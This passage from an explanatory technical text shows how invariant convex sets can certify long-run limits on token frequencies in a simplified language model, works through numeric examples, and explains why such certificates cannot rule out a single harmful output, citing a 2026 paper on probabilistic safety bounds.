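A certificate needs a set that the frequencies cannot leave, even if they never settle. The equation for the one-layer model gives a simple test for such a set. Let C be a closed convex set of token distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two points in C is also in C. If π*(P) is in C whenever P is in C, then C is invariant for the limiting equation.

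To see why, follow the equation for a short time ε. The frequencies move from P to approximately

P + ε(π*(P) − P) = (1 − ε)P + επ*(P).

This is a weighted average of P and π*(P), which are both in C, so the new point is also in C. The exact solution is the limit of many such steps as ε shrinks to zero. Every step stays in C, and C is closed, so the limit is in C.

The two-token model from the discussion of global layers writes token 1 next with probability

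q(p) = ½ × (1 + tanh(c(2p − 1))),

where p is the share of token 1 so far and c falls as the temperature rises. The current token makes no difference in this model, so π*(P) gives token 1 the share q(p). Suppose token 1 is undesirable and its share should not exceed b. The certificate is B(p) = p − b, and the set to keep is the interval from 0 to b. Because q rises with p, one calculation is enough to check the whole interval: the set is invariant if q(b) ≤ b.

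| Limit b | q(b) at c = 2 | Invariant? | q(b) at c = 0.5 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | No | 0.273 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | Yes | 0.354 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.310 | Yes | 0.450 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.690 | No | 0.550 | Yes |

At c = 2, token 1 stays rare in a text that starts with little of it, so limits of 0.2 and 0.4 on its share hold. At the higher temperature, c = 0.5, its share always converges to one half, so no limit below one half can hold, which rules out the useful certificates.

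The rock-paper-scissors model shows the reverse. At the strength used in the paper's illustration, no token ever has a probability above 0.944, so the set in which every token's share is at most 0.95 is invariant, even though the frequencies never settle.

For a larger vocabulary, a designer could limit one token's share to b without computing π*(P). They would only need to show that whenever the token's share is at most b, the probability that it comes next is at most b, whatever the current token is. The long-run share is an average of these probabilities, so it cannot exceed b. The convexity argument also extends to the equation for many layers, with Γ(η) in place of π*(P). But the designer would then have to prove a property of Γ for every cache distribution in the set, without a simple formula like q(p) for a trained model.

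### From the equation to real text

The limiting equation leaves out the randomness of sampling. Suppose the two-token model at c = 2 has written ten tokens, two of them token 1, so p = 0.2. If the next token is also token 1, p rises to 0.27, outside the certified interval. The chance of six token 1s in a row is about 1 in 9,300, and they would raise p to 0.5, from which it may settle near 0.98. Reaching p = 0.5 from 200 in 1,000 tokens would take 600 in a row, which is far less likely but still possible under full-support sampling.

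Blumer and colleagues prove that the gap between the text and the equation disappears as the text grows, but they give no length at which it becomes small. The constants in their proof suggest that this length could be enormous. One step bounds how much the starting text still affects the model's recent tokens. With logits between −10 and 10 and a temperature of 1, this bound takes about 340 million tokens to fall by half in a model with only global layers, and about 10⁸⁷⁰ tokens if local layers make the next token depend on the last 100 tokens.

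Real models probably forget much faster than this worst case, but a certificate can use only what someone has proved. The equation also assumes that the model generates every new token. In a conversation, the user's messages add entries too, and a determined user could push the proportions out of the set.

### One unsafe output

Even if the text followed the equation exactly, the certificate would cover only long-run frequencies. One token changes the share of any entry by at most 1/(t + 1), or about one in a million after a million tokens. If an agent reveals a password once in a text of that length, the distribution barely changes. A limit of 0.2 on an unsafe token's share would permit 200,000 occurrences in the same text.

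Setting the limit to zero does not help. The set p = 0 is invariant only if q(0) = 0, but at c = 2, q(0) is 0.018, so the model can write token 1 even if that token has never appeared. The set p = 0 also fails to be invariant for every other model of this kind that samples with full support, because such a model gives every token a positive probability.

A filter could force the probability to zero, but the distribution would still be a poor record of whether the event had happened. A single occurrence has a share of only 1/t, which approaches zero as the text grows. No continuous function of the distribution can therefore separate "never" from "once" by a fixed margin at every length, as a single stored bit can.

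Limits on proportions suit rules where one extra sentence does little harm. For example, a company might want at most 5 per cent of a chatbot's output to be promotional, or most of a long text to be in one language. In the one-layer model, the distribution also doesn't record the order of events, and neither did the linear-attention matrix.

For a harmful event that must not happen even once, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that the model produces a harmful output for a fixed prompt and maximum length. It treats harmful texts as bad prefixes, so a later apology does not cancel the violation.

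One of their methods samples many outputs and calculates a confidence interval. If 1,000 samples contain no harmful output, their formula gives 99 per cent confidence that the probability of a harmful output is below about 0.53 per cent. Their main method searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound, because the search may miss some harmful outputs but counts only those the model can produce. A safety certificate needs an upper bound, which still comes only from sampling and holds for one prompt and one length at a time.
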